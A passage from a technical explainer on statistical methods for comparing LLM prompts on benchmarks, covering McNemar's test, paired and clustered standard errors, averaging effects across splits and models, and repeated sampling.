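On the medium split, the paired z-score of 2.0 would pass the usual 5% test, but the exact p-value is 0.092. The exact test is more reliable here because the normal approximation is rough with only 13 discordant problems.

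A gain of 15 problems can be strong or weak evidence, depending on how many answers changed to produce it:

| Gained | Lost | Net gain | McNemar's z | Exact p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 | 0 | 15 | 3.9 | 0.00006 |
| 24 | 9 | 15 | 2.6 | 0.0135 |
| 30 | 15 | 15 | 2.2 | 0.036 |
| 45 | 30 | 15 | 1.7 | 0.11 |

The bottom row is close to what we would expect if the two prompts' results were unrelated, and its 1.7 sigma matches the result of the unpaired formula. All four rows are compatible with the published scores of 48% and 58%.

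Evaluators now regularly use these tests to compare prompts. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) ran five models on the same 164 programming problems under 27 combinations of instructions, and used McNemar's test because every condition shared the problems. *FutureBench* (2026) measured how often models adopt a false answer from a passage in the prompt, comparing four prompts on the same 902 items and publishing the discordant counts. Switching from a prompt that put the passage first to one that asked for verification lowered the rate in all five models (exact p < 0.001 for each). The method is the same whether the outcome measured is a bad behavior or a right answer. Questions on which the conditions agree "do not affect the test" (*Answer First, Reason Later*, 2026).

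Some studies pair scores by model instead of by problem. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) paired each model's score with and without chain of thought and tested whether the changes tended to go in one direction. Reasoning scores rose systematically, but the evidence did not support a change in knowledge scores. This method tests whether chain of thought tends to help models like these, but establishing that a particular model improved requires the problem-level counts.

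### The floor for small splits

With m discordant problems, the smallest two-sided p-value the exact test can give is 2 × 0.5^m, which occurs when all m favor the same prompt. Six problems are enough to get below 0.05. A three-sigma result requires a p-value of about 0.0027. Nine problems in one direction give 0.0039, and ten give 0.0020. A split therefore needs at least ten discordant problems to show a three-sigma effect, and if it has exactly ten, all of them must favor the same prompt.

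On a split of 50 problems, ten gains without a loss are an effect of 20 points. On a split of 30, they are 33 points. Every loss raises the requirement further:

| Problems lost | Gains needed for three sigma |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 13 |
| 2 | 15 |
| 3 | 17 |

On the easy split in the example, the direct-answer prompt got 36 of 50 problems right, so chain of thought could gain at most 14. Because it lost three, it would have needed 17 gains. Even with all 14 possible gains, which would have raised the score from 72% to 94%, the p-value would have been 0.013.

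*Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) omits significance tests for its smaller benchmarks because McNemar's test has too little power there. The power is indeed low, but omitting the test leaves any gains on those benchmarks untested. Running the test and printing the counts would tell readers more. The paper also uses a one-sided test, which considers only whether its method helps and so halves the p-value. That is hard to justify for chain of thought, which sometimes lowers scores, as in the German results.

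Small effects can be significant on large benchmarks. Suppose a model solves 50% of 1,000 problems, and with a new prompt it solves ten that it had missed and still solves all those it had solved before. Its score rises by only 1 point, and the 95% confidence intervals for the two scores, each about 6 points wide, overlap by about 5 points, but the exact p-value for the difference is 0.002.

### When only the totals are public

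Most papers report scores without discordant counts. In that case, Wang's rule of thumb is that the paired standard error of the difference between two models is about the same as the standard error of one model's score.

SE(A − B) ≈ SE(A)

For two models of similar accuracy, the unpaired formula gives a standard error √2 times as large as the rule does, so the rule amounts to assuming a correlation of about 0.5 between their results. Wang checked the rule by calculating the paired standard error for more than 100,000 pairs of models across many benchmarks. On most benchmarks, the standard errors followed a predictable curve that depended only on accuracy. The plots leave out pairs whose scores differ by more than five standard errors, because those differences are clearly significant.

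A simple statistical model explains the curve's shape. Suppose both models have the same probability u of answering a given problem correctly, where u varies by problem, and they answer independently. The difference on that problem then has variance 2u(1 − u). Wang found that the probabilities roughly follow a Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution, where p is overall accuracy, so most problems are either nearly always solved or nearly always missed. Averaging 2u(1 − u) over this distribution gives exactly p(1 − p), the variance of a single model's answers.

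Wang illustrates the savings with HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems, for models that solve about half of them:

| Analysis | SE of the difference | Difference needed for p < 0.05 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unpaired | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, answers averaged | 4 | 8 |
| Paired | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, answers averaged | 1–2 | 2–4 |

"Averaged" means that each model answers every problem many times, which removes most of the answer-sampling noise. Even without averaging, pairing lowers the detectable difference from 11 points to 8. Wang notes that the Llama 3 report used unpaired 95% intervals of about 7 points either side on such benchmarks. By that method, two models must differ by about 10 points for the difference to be statistically significant, and many of the report's comparisons show smaller differences.

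### Does the rule hold for two prompts on one model?

Wang's evidence comes from pairs of models, and comparing two prompts on one model could give a larger or smaller standard error. The model has the same knowledge with both prompts, which should make the results more alike than those of two separate models and so reduce the standard error. But the explanation for the rule depends on each problem being equally hard for both models in a pair. Chain of thought can make a long calculation much easier while leaving a question of fact as hard as before, which could increase the standard error.

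Older evidence suggests that the wording of a chain-of-thought prompt affects a model's answers less than whether the model writes out its reasoning. In *Text and Patterns*, Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh (2022) replaced the numbers, names or dates in the prompts' worked examples with placeholders or odd values. They used Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, to measure how consistently a model gave the same answers with two different prompts. Kappa was above 0.4, and in some cases above 0.61, between the ordinary chain-of-thought prompt and the altered ones, but below 0.2 between direct answering and the altered prompts.

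These figures overstate the disagreement that matters here, because kappa falls when the two prompts give different wrong answers, even though a problem that both get wrong is not discordant. On GSM8K, the main model in the study was right only 10% of the time when it answered directly and 27% of the time with chain of thought, so there were many chances for the two prompts to give different wrong answers. Still, the contrast suggests that the rule is more likely to be too optimistic for comparisons between chain of thought and direct answers than for comparisons between two versions of chain of thought.

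*Revision or Re-Solving?* (2026) published discordant counts that allow a direct check of the rule, though they compare setups of a multi-model pipeline instead of prompts. The counts imply 198 questions from GPQA, a benchmark of hard science questions. In one comparison, the setups scored 79.3% and 74.7%, with discordant counts of 16 and 7. The paired standard error is 2.4 points, so the rule's prediction of about 3 is roughly a quarter too high. In another, the scores were 76.3% and 61.6%, with counts of 45 and 16. The paired standard error is 3.8 points, so the rule's prediction of 3.0 to 3.5, depending on which score is used, is somewhat too low. Both predictions are closer than those of the unpaired formula, which gives 4.2 and 4.6.

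Wang also reports exceptions, two of which concern chain of thought. At low temperature, which makes a model's answers less varied, the standard errors of chain-of-thought answers departed from the predicted curve. On multiple-choice benchmarks where models score close to chance, results from different runs are effectively unrelated because lucky guesses don't recur, so the unpaired formula is the better choice.

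PaLM's result on AQuA is 2.6 sigma by the unpaired formula, while Wang's rule would give at least 3.5, enough to pass a three-sigma threshold. The 2.6 figure is safer because the rule fails when scores are close to what guessing would get. AQuA offers five options per question, so guessing gets 20%, and PaLM scored only 25.2% without chain of thought. The rule is better suited to the reworded prompt on MultiArith, which compares two versions of chain of thought on problems that a model can't easily guess. There, it raises the significance of the gain from 1.4 sigma to about 2.0, which luck could still reasonably explain.

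For the running example, the rule gives an estimated standard error of 4.1 points, and the counts give 3.7. Someone with only the totals could reasonably report both the rule's 2.4 sigma and the unpaired 1.7 sigma, but there is no reason to use either figure when the problem-level results are available.

### Intervals and software

The paired standard error also gives a confidence interval for the effect. For all 150 problems, the interval is 10 plus or minus 1.96 × 3.7 points, or roughly +3 to +17 points. On small benchmarks, this interval has the same weakness as the ordinary interval for one score. If a model gets exactly the same problems right with both prompts, b and c are both zero, and the interval shrinks to contain only zero.

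Bowyer and colleagues extended their simulations to this kind of interval, using pairs of models whose results were usually positively correlated. For each problem, they drew two correlated numbers from a bell curve, one for each model, and marked a model right if its number was above zero. They set the curve's center to give the intended accuracy. On the small benchmarks, the paired interval and the bootstrap contained the true difference much less often than they should have.

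A Bayesian interval did better, and the team recommends it for small benchmarks. To calculate it, they draw 10,000 random combinations of two accuracies and a correlation, weight each by how probable it makes the observed results, and take the middle 95% of the weighted differences between the two accuracies. As a simpler alternative, they suggest calculating a Beta posterior for each score separately and subtracting random draws from the two, which ignores the pairing and usually gives a wider interval. The exact sign test avoids the paired interval's defect because its p-value comes from coin-toss probabilities, whatever the benchmark's size.

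*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a Python library that automates most of this work. It takes a table of results with one row per problem and model, and returns the difference, an interval and a p-value. Its McNemar test uses the exact calculation for fewer than 25 discordant problems and the corrected chi-squared formula otherwise, so it would report a p-value of 0.015 for the running example. The library also offers a *permutation test*, which randomly reverses the sign of each problem's difference many times and counts how often the average is at least as far from zero as the observed average. For right-or-wrong answers, this amounts to the sign test, since reversing a zero changes nothing. Unlike McNemar's test, the permutation test also works for partial credit.

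Chandrahas applied the library to nine models' published scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark with 14,042 questions. Only the totals were public, so the analysis had to be unpaired. Of the eight gaps between neighbors in the ranking, three were not significant after correcting for the 36 possible comparisons, and the largest of these was 1.3 points. Chandrahas treats three as an upper limit because the models probably missed many of the same questions, so a paired test on per-question answers could have found some of those gaps significant.

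## Averaging over splits, benchmarks and models

Studies of chain-of-thought prompting usually report an effect for each split, benchmark or model, and then average the effects. The average needs its own standard error. Random errors in the individual effects partly cancel, so the average can be significant even if no individual effect is. How much they cancel depends on the weights and on whether the errors are independent.

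### The error of an average

Let e₁ to e_J be J effects, with weights w₁ to w_J that add up to 1. If luck makes e₁ one point too high, the average comes out w₁ points too high. Each effect therefore contributes its variance times the square of its weight, and if the errors are independent, these contributions add:

SE of the average = √(w₁²SE₁² + w₂²SE₂² + … + w_J²SE_J²)

With equal weights and the same standard error s for every effect, this is s/√J.

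In the running example, the unpaired standard errors of the three effects are 8.4 points (easy), 9.9 (medium) and 8.9 (hard). The equally weighted average effect is 10 points, with a standard error of √(8.4² + 9.9² + 8.9²)/3, or 5.2 points. The average is therefore 1.9 sigma from zero, although no single split exceeded 1.4 sigma. Averaging the three standard errors would give about 9 points, which is correct only if the sampling errors of the three splits are perfectly correlated.

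Treating the 150 problems as one random sample, without regard to the splits, gives the same 10-point effect with a standard error of 5.7 points, or 1.7 sigma. This pooled standard error includes variation in the mix of easy and hard problems. Another random sample could contain 60 easy problems and 40 hard ones, for example, which would raise the score. The benchmark has a fixed number of each, 50, so its score can't vary for this reason.

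The variance of a single answer is the average variance within the splits plus the variance of the splits' accuracies. This sum is 0.1977 + 0.0459 = 0.2436 with the chain-of-thought prompt and 0.2112 + 0.0384 = 0.2496 with the direct-answer prompt. Fixing the size of each split removes the second term from each sum, which reduces the standard error of the difference to √((0.1977 + 0.2112)/150), again 5.2 points.

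The paired standard errors from the previous section (6.5, 6.9 and 5.9 points) combine to 3.7 points, so the paired average is 2.7 sigma from zero. Pooling all 150 paired results gave the same figures to one decimal place. Fixed splits barely reduce the standard error because pairing has already cancelled the differences in difficulty. They can only remove the variation in the effects themselves, which range from 6 to 14 points, and that variation is tiny compared with the variation between individual problems.

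An evaluator has to define the splits before seeing the results. Someone who sorts problems into "easy" and "hard" by whether the model solved them can't use this formula, because chance then affects which split each problem falls into.

Some benchmarks combine their tasks with a harmonic mean, which one low score can drag down. The standard error of any such summary can be found by replacing each weight with the summary's derivative, which is how much the summary moves when that score moves by a point. In the example, the harmonic mean of the three splits rises 9.4 points, from 39.3% to 48.7%. The unpaired standard error of this effect is 8.2 points, compared with 5.2 for the plain average, because nearly all the weight falls on the hard split. The effect is therefore 1.1 sigma, down from 1.9 with the plain average of the same answers.

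### Choosing the weights

Weighting splits or benchmarks equally gives the effect on the average split or benchmark, while weighting them by problem count gives the effect on the average problem. The two averages are the same in the running example but differ for the four PaLM 540B results in the previous section, where the effects ranged from +1.8 points on ASDiv to +39.0 on GSM8K.

A third choice is to use the weights that minimize the standard error of the average. At the minimum, moving a little weight from one effect to another must leave the variance unchanged, so w × SE² must be the same for every effect. The weights are therefore proportional to 1/SE², hence the name *inverse-variance weights*, and the standard error of the average is 1/√(1/SE₁² + … + 1/SE_J²).

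| Weights | Weight on AQuA | Average effect | SE | Sigma |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal | 25% | +15.3 points | 1.3 | 12.2 |
| By problem count | 5.4% | +14.5 | 0.9 | 15.8 |
| Inverse-variance | 5.1% | +14.5 | 0.9 | 15.8 |

With equal weights, AQuA accounts for 66% of the variance of the average, though it has only 254 of the 4,669 problems. Because p(1 − p) changes slowly when accuracy p is in the middle of the scale, the standard errors depend mostly on the number of problems, and inverse-variance weights are nearly proportional to the problem counts. Evaluators therefore gain little by using inverse-variance weights instead of problem counts unless some scores are close to 0% or 100%, where inverse-variance weights are unreliable.

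Suppose the running example had a fourth split of 50 trivial problems, all of which the model solves with both prompts. The effect on that split is zero and so is its standard error, whether paired or unpaired, so its inverse-variance weight is infinite. The weighted average is then exactly zero, with no uncertainty, regardless of the results on the other 150 problems. Equal weights give a sensible average of 7.5 points, with a paired standard error of 2.8. That is still 2.7 sigma, because the extra split shrinks the effect and its standard error by the same factor.

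A nearly perfect split can also dominate the average. If chain of thought fixes one wrong answer on the trivial split and introduces no new errors, the effect there is 2 points with a standard error of 2.0. That split then gets 78% of the weight, which lowers the average to 3.7 points. Smoothing the scores, for instance by taking each variance from the Beta posterior, prevents infinite weights, but the trivial split would still get 78% of the weight if both prompts scored 50 out of 50.

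A prompt can't do much to raise a score that is already near 100%, and scores near 100% also have the smallest standard errors. Inverse-variance weighting therefore gives more weight to the splits where a large gain was impossible. It suits repeated measurements of one quantity, such as the same effect measured on several random subsets of one benchmark. For splits of different difficulty, weighting equally or by problem count is safer, and the evaluator should choose between the two before looking at the effects.

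Bowyer and colleagues object to combining sub-tasks for a different reason. They argue that results from two sub-tasks can't be independent and identically distributed, so a large benchmark doesn't justify using the central limit theorem, and each sub-task needs separate treatment. They are right about the score on each sub-task. The objection is weaker for the average, because versions of the theorem cover independent quantities with different distributions, as long as a few of them don't dominate the variance. For example, an equal-weight average over 20 sub-tasks of 50 problems each uses 1,000 answers. Those answers must still be independent, which is harder to ensure than the variance condition.

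### Averages over models

Two effects have independent errors if knowing that luck raised one doesn't help us predict whether luck raised the other. Independence is a reasonable assumption for two splits whose problems were chosen separately. It fails if the same problem counts toward both "algebra" and "hard", or if two benchmarks include problems from the same exam. It also fails, less obviously, when several models are tested on the same benchmark.

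Chain of thought helps on some problems, such as long calculations, and can hurt on others. If a benchmark happens to contain unusually many problems where it helps, the measured benefit will be too large for every model tested on it, and averaging over more models will not correct this.

Suppose J effects each have standard error s, and every pair of them has correlation r. The variance of their sum contains J variances of s² and J(J − 1) covariances of rs². Dividing by J² gives

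variance of the average = s²(1 + (J − 1)r)/J

The formula that assumes independence gives a variance of s²/J, so the true standard error is larger by a factor of √(1 + (J − 1)r). For six models, this factor is √(1 + 5r).

| Correlation r | SE of the average | Compared with the independent formula | Equivalent number of independent models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.41 s | 1.00 times | 6 |
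| 0.1 | 0.50 s | 1.22 | 4 |
| 0.3 | 0.65 s | 1.58 | 2.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.76 s | 1.87 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 1.00 s | 2.45 | 1 |

If six models gain 6 points on average and each effect has a standard error of 4 points, the average gain is 3.7 sigma from zero if the effects are independent, but 2.0 sigma if their errors have a correlation of 0.5. Adding problems would help by reducing each effect's standard error. Adding models would help little, since at that correlation the average over infinitely many models has the same standard error as the average over two independent ones.

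The r in this formula is the correlation between the models' *effects*, which is probably lower than the correlation between their scores. Many of the same problems are hard for both models, but subtracting one prompt's result from the other's removes much of that shared difficulty. Randomness in each model's answers lowers the correlation further. So r may be lower than 0.5, but assuming it is zero requires evidence.

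An evaluator who has the problem-level results does not need to guess r. They can average the models' differences (each +1, 0 or −1) on each problem, then compute the ordinary standard error of those averages across problems. This standard error already accounts for all correlations between the models.

Even when a paper gives only totals, the formula puts limits on the standard error. The earlier figure of 3.4 sigma for the German drop on MLRBench is correct if chance errors were identical at all three text lengths. If the errors were independent, the standard error would be 1.8 points and the drop about 6 sigma.

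### Problems that come in groups

The same correlation can occur inside one benchmark, for example within a group of questions about the same passage. Statisticians call such a group a *cluster*. Miller adapts a standard method from the social sciences, the *clustered standard error*. Where s_i,c is the score on question i in cluster c, s̄ is the overall average and n is the number of questions,

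clustered SE = √(SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (s_i,c − s̄)(s_j,c − s̄))

The sum runs over every ordered pair of different questions in the same cluster. If the scores on two questions tend to fall on the same side of the average, the product of their deviations is usually positive and the standard error grows. If the scores within a cluster are unrelated, the products cancel on average and the ordinary standard error remains. If they are always identical, each cluster counts as a single observation.

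To compare two models, Miller applies the formula to the differences between their scores on each question. The same method works for two prompts, with d_i,c as the difference between the prompts' scores. The formula then simplifies to summing the deviations d_i,c − d̄ within each cluster, squaring each cluster's total, adding the squares, taking the square root and dividing by n. Five questions in one cluster whose differences are each 0.5 above the average contribute 2.5², or 6.25, to the sum of squares. If they were independent, they would contribute 5 × 0.5², or 1.25.

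Miller measured the difference on three benchmarks, DROP, RACE-H and MGSM, using Anthropic's models. DROP and RACE-H test reading comprehension. MGSM has 250 grade-school mathematics problems, each in ten languages.

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Ordinary SE | Clustered SE | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |
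| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |

MGSM has ten versions of each problem, so the formula for correlated effects gives 1.88² = 1 + 9r, and the correlation between two versions is about 0.28. Even this moderate correlation makes the 2,500 questions equivalent to only about 700 independent ones. DROP has nearly three times as many questions as RACE-H but is equivalent to only about 1,000 independent questions, compared with about 2,900 for RACE-H.

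All three ratios are for single scores. The ratio for a chain-of-thought effect could be lower, because a hard passage lowers scores under both prompts and much of that cancels in the difference. It could still be well above 1 if chain of thought helps with some passages and hurts with others, so an evaluator has to calculate it from the differences in score.

Splits and clusters are both groups of problems, but accounting for splits lowers the standard error, while accounting for clusters raises it. A new version of the running benchmark would again have 50 easy, 50 medium and 50 hard problems, so fixing the splits removes a source of luck. A new version of DROP would have different passages, and the choice of passages adds luck. Whether to treat groups as fixed or as clusters depends on the claim. Researchers can treat subjects as fixed if their claim is only about those subjects, but have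 to treat them as clusters if they generalize to others.

The clustered formula also needs many clusters. If a benchmark had only one passage, the deviations from the mean within that cluster would add up to zero, and the formula would give a standard error of zero. Bowyer and colleagues simulated small clustered benchmarks by drawing an overall accuracy for the model, drawing an accuracy for each cluster around it, and then generating the answers. On these benchmarks, both the ordinary and the clustered intervals contained the true accuracy too rarely. Of the methods they tried, only a Bayesian model that included the clusters had the right coverage at every size.

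### What an average hides

The average effect of +14.5 points for PaLM has a small standard error, but it describes none of the four benchmarks well. The effect was 39 points on one and 2 on another. An average can be precise even when the effects vary widely, so evaluators need a separate test of whether the effects differ.

For two splits, the test divides the difference between their effects by √(SE₁² + SE₂²). In the running example, the effects on the medium and hard splits differ by 8 points with a paired standard error of 9.1, so the difference is 0.9 sigma. Comparing the splits' separate significance levels, 2.0 sigma for medium and 1.0 for hard, is not a substitute for this test and gives no evidence that chain of thought helps more on medium problems.

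For three or more effects, a common choice is Cochran's Q, named after the statistician William Cochran:

Q = (e₁ − ē)²/SE₁² + … + (e_J − ē)²/SE_J²

Here ē is the average with inverse-variance weights. If the true effects are all equal and their errors are independent, Q averages J − 1 and approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with J − 1 degrees of freedom. The three splits in the example give Q = 0.8, below the expected 2, and a p-value of 0.68. The four PaLM effects give Q = 295, compared with an expected 3, so chance can't explain why GSM8K gained so much more than ASDiv. Q and its weights are undefined when a split has a standard error of zero.

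A large p-value from this test is weak evidence that the effects are equal. The standard error of the difference between two effects is twice that of their equal-weight average, so detecting a difference of a given size takes four times as many problems as detecting an average of that size. For two splits of 50 problems each, with paired standard errors of 6.5 points, the effects would have to differ by 18 points to reach p < 0.05.

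When effects differ in sign, their average can be close to zero even though the prompt matters. The four MLRBench effects given earlier ranged from −10.5 points for German to +2.9 for Vietnamese. With a cautious standard error of about 3 points for each, their average is −2.3 points, which is only 1.5 sigma from zero. But Q is 11 (p = 0.012), so the effect probably differs between languages. These are only four of the benchmark's seven languages, and the calculation treats them as independent. If they share translated questions, the average is less certain than calculated here, and the differences between languages are more certain.

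When effects differ widely between benchmarks, the significance of their average depends on what it is meant to represent. The 12.2 sigma for PaLM with equal weights applies only to the average over those four benchmarks. A claim about word-problem benchmarks in general has to treat the four as a sample, and the standard error then comes from the spread of their effects. The effects have a standard deviation of 16.3 points, which gives a standard error of 16.3/√4 = 8.2 points, so the average of 15.3 points is only 1.9 standard errors from zero. Because the spread is estimated from just four benchmarks, the appropriate distribution is Student's t instead of the normal one, and it gives a p-value of about 0.16. The four results show clearly that chain of thought helped PaLM on some benchmarks, but they leave its average benefit on others very uncertain.

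### A published average, recalculated

In *MultiZebraLogic*, Bruun and Smart (2025) averaged effects over 18 puzzle sizes. They changed the clues in a puzzle instead of the prompt, but the statistics are the same. In a zebra puzzle, the solver uses a list of clues to work out who lives in which house and facts such as each resident's pet or job. Bruun and Smart added *red herrings*, clues that contribute nothing to the solution, such as the fact that snails are molluscs.

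They generated 100 puzzles of each size, from two objects with one attribute each up to four objects with five attributes each and five objects with three. Every puzzle started with five red herrings, and they removed four or all five to make versions with one and none. They compared the accuracy of o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, on the three versions. One red herring lowered accuracy by 0.9 points on average, with a reported error of 0.3 (t = 2.99). Five lowered it by 3.2 points, with a reported error of 0.7 (t = 4.77).

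An appendix gives the general propagation rule, with squared errors multiplied by squared derivatives. For an average over 18 sizes, each derivative is 1/18. The reported errors don't match this rule. For 4×5 puzzles, accuracy was 42% with five red herrings and 15 points higher with none, and each difference at that size has an error of about 7 points. That size alone gives the average an error of 7/18, or 0.39 points, which is more than the reported 0.3. Including the 5×3 puzzles, which the model solved 73% of the time with five red herrings, raises the minimum error to about 0.5 points. Even if the other 16 sizes had no error, the effect of one red herring would be at most about 1.8 sigma.

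A paired analysis could reduce the error because the versions contained the same puzzles, but Bruun and Smart acknowledge treating the scores as independent. With a correlation of 0.5 between versions, the 4×5 puzzles would still contribute 0.27 points. That is most of the reported error, so the other sizes would have to add very little.

For the average, the appendix uses a different formula, based on the spread of the 18 differences:

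√(Σ (difference − average)²/(18 − 1))

This is the standard deviation of the differences between sizes. The printed formula omits the division by √18 needed to turn it into the standard error of their average. The reported numbers don't match the printed formula either. With five red herrings, the 4×5 drop is 11.8 points from the average, so the formula must give at least 2.9 points, four times the reported 0.7. Dividing by √18 lowers that minimum to 0.7, but the result equals the minimum only if the other 17 sizes all had the same drop, about 2.5 points. But Bruun and Smart found that the drop appeared in the large puzzles and that the small ones were easy with or without red herrings.

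Even if the errors do come from the spread, a t of 2.99 based on 18 differences has a p-value of about 0.008, compared with 0.003 under the normal distribution. The effect of a single red herring is therefore doubtful. The effect of five is more secure, since it would still be 3.2 sigma with an error of a full point. Bruun and Smart also report drops of more than 2 sigma at five sizes, when fewer than one would be expected by chance. Some of these may be weaker than they look, because the ordinary formula is unreliable near 100%. By that formula, a fall from 100 puzzles solved to 96 is 2.04 sigma, but the exact sign test gives a p-value of 0.125.

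The 3.2-point average also depends on which puzzle sizes it includes. Adding more small puzzles that o3-mini always solves would push it toward zero, and removing the small ones would raise it. Bruun and Smart chose the 4×5 size for testing reasoning models. At that size, the drop was 15 points with an error of 7, or 2.1 sigma by the unpaired formula.

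## Repeated answers to the same problem

The standard errors so far assume one answer per problem. An evaluator can instead collect several answers to each problem and average their scores, which is often cheaper than writing new problems. Averaging reduces answer-sampling noise but not question-sampling noise.

### Splitting the variance

Let x be the model's true accuracy on one problem, meaning the share of endless attempts that it would get right, and let μ be the average of x over all problems in the population. A single answer scores s = x + ε, where ε is the luck of that attempt. Its distance from the overall average is

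s − μ = (x − μ) + ε

Squaring this and averaging gives the variance. The cross term, 2(x − μ)ε, disappears because ε averages zero on every problem, however hard the problem is. This leaves the *law of total variance*:

variance of one answer = Var(x) + E[σ²]

Var(x) is the variance of true accuracy x across problems, and it causes question-sampling noise. σ² is the variance of repeated answers to the same problem, which is x(1 − x) when answers are scored right or wrong. Its average over problems, E[σ²], causes answer-sampling noise.

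Suppose there are only two problems, and the model solves one 90% of the time and the other 30% of the time. An evaluator picks one at random and asks it once. The average accuracy is 60%, and each problem is 30 percentage points away from it, so Var(x) is 0.3², or 0.09. E[σ²] is the average of 0.9 × 0.1 and 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.15. The two terms add up to 0.24, which equals p(1 − p) when p is 0.6.

If the evaluator asks the chosen problem K times and averages the answers, the variance becomes 0.09 + 0.15/K. Five answers halve it to 0.12, but no number of answers can bring it below 0.09, because the evaluator might have picked the other problem. For a benchmark of n problems,

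SE = √((Var(x) + E[σ²]/K)/n)

### How many answers are enough?

Miller works through a case in which every true accuracy from 0% to 100% is equally common. Var(x) is then 1/12, and E[σ²] is 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6, twice Var(x). The last column of this table applies the result to a benchmark of 150 problems.

| Answers per problem (K) | Variance compared with K = 1 | SE with 150 problems |
| --- | --- | --- |
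| 1 | 1 | 4.1 points |
| 2 | 2/3 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 1/2 | 2.9 |
| 6 | 4/9 | 2.7 |
| Unlimited | 1/3 | 2.4 |

Two answers per problem cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but the reduction can never exceed two thirds. Miller advises raising K until E[σ²]/K is much smaller than Var(x), after which more answers make little difference.

Four answers to each of 150 problems require 600 model calls. One answer to each of 600 problems requires the same number and gives a standard error of 2.0 points instead of 2.9. New problems are therefore the better purchase if they cost nothing to write, but they usually do. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, minimize the variance for a fixed budget. If a new problem costs c_p and an answer costs c_g, the best number of answers per problem is

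K = √(E[σ²]/Var(x) × c_p/c_g)

If difficulty is evenly spread and adding a problem costs as much as 50 answers, the optimal number of answers per problem, K, is 10. Someone using an existing benchmark usually can't add problems, so collecting more answers to each problem is the only way to reduce the noise.

An evaluator can estimate the two variances from a pilot with two or three answers per problem. The variance of the per-problem averages overestimates Var(x), because averaging K answers leaves some random variation, so the evaluator has to subtract an estimate of E[σ²]/K. Wang tested the equivalent correction for the difference between two models, using five answers per problem from MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. Without the correction, the estimated question-sampling variance had a typical error of 70%, even with 2,000 resampled problems.

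### What pairing leaves behind

For two prompts on the same problems, let x₁ and x₂ be the true accuracies on a problem with each prompt. The paired standard error is

SE of the effect = √((Var(x₁ − x₂) + E[σ₁² + σ₂²]/K)/n)

Subtracting paired scores (x₁ − x₂) cancels the difficulty they share, but not the randomness in sampling each answer. The two answer-sampling variances add, so this noise makes up a larger share of the total variance in a paired comparison than in a single score.

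Wang measured answer-sampling noise ("prediction noise") and question-sampling noise ("data noise") for pairs of models on many benchmarks. Answer-sampling noise was usually larger, especially at temperatures between 0.7 and 1. On MATH500, the question-sampling standard error was typically less than half the answer-sampling one. The ratio was only about a sixth for two versions of a model trained from the same starting point and tested on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks. At that ratio, averaging 36 answers per task would make the two standard errors equal and cut the total standard error to about a quarter. Wang had no such set of repeated answers for these two versions, but averaging each one's results over five consecutive stages of training raised the difference between them from 1.7 sigma to 3.5.

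Zhou and colleagues found much smaller benefits from repetition. They ran 16 models on 99 recent programming problems from the website LeetCode, with five answers per problem for each of two prompts. On average, the five answers were all correct or all wrong for 80% of the problems, so there was little variation for repetition to average out. Even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the confidence interval by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the most variable one.

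The two findings are compatible, because Zhou and colleagues' figures are for single scores and Wang's are for differences. Zhou and colleagues also used a low temperature, 0.3. In their data, the answer-sampling variance, E[σ²], was about 0.28 times the question-sampling variance, Var(x). If two prompts have similar variances and their true accuracies correlate at r across problems, pairing multiplies the question-sampling variance by 1 − r relative to the answer-sampling variance. Answer-sampling noise would therefore be the larger part of the noise in a paired comparison on the same benchmark if r were above about 0.72, a plausible value for two similar prompts.

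In the running example, the variance of the difference on one problem was 0.21, but one answer per prompt isn't enough to determine how much of that comes from each source. The table below shows two possible splits, assuming the effect stays at 10 points.

| Answers per prompt | Two thirds answer-sampling | One third answer-sampling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | SE 3.7 (2.7 sigma) | SE 3.7 (2.7 sigma) |
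| 2 | 3.1 (3.3) | 3.4 (2.9) |
| 5 | 2.6 (3.9) | 3.2 (3.1) |
| 10 | 2.4 (4.2) | 3.1 (3.2) |
| Unlimited | 2.2 (4.6) | 3.1 (3.3) |

A precise average can also exaggerate how much a prompt matters in practice. Wang imagines one model with a 60% chance of answering each question correctly and another with a 90% chance. If each model answers every question many times and submits its most common answer, both approach 100% accuracy. Chain of thought could produce a gain like the one from 60% to 90% by making a model more consistent on problems where its most common answer was already correct.

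### Reading the probability of a direct answer

On a multiple-choice benchmark, a model that answers directly can give its choice in a single token, and it computes a probability for every possible token before choosing one. If it gives the correct letter a probability of 0.7, its true accuracy on that problem is 70%, and the evaluator can record 0.7 without sampling any answers. Miller recommends this wherever the probabilities are available, because it removes answer-sampling noise entirely. If difficulty is evenly spread across problems, this reduces the variance by the full two thirds in a single pass.

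With chain of thought, the probability of the final letter depends on the reasoning before it, so reading that probability once doesn't give the model's true accuracy on the question. The model might give the correct letter a probability of 99% after one line of reasoning and 2% after another. Its true accuracy is the average over every line of reasoning it could write, weighted by how likely each is. There are far too many to list, so the evaluator has to sample some of them.

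Reasoning may also make answers more variable. *Benchmarking the Thinking Mode of Multimodal Large Language Models in Clinical Tasks* (2025) tested two models on medical image questions, asking each question three times at a temperature of 0.8. Switching on built-in reasoning lowered the consistency of answers by 8.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and by 0.84% for Seed1.5-VL.

An evaluator can combine the two methods by reading the probabilities for the direct-answer prompt and using all the samples for chain of thought. This makes the estimated effect more precise but changes what it means. Reading the first token's probability prevents the model from reasoning before it answers, so the effect compares chain of thought with a forced direct answer instead of a requested one.

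### Why temperature zero doesn't help

At a temperature of zero, a model decodes greedily and should give the same answer every time. Miller advises against using this setting to remove answer-sampling noise.

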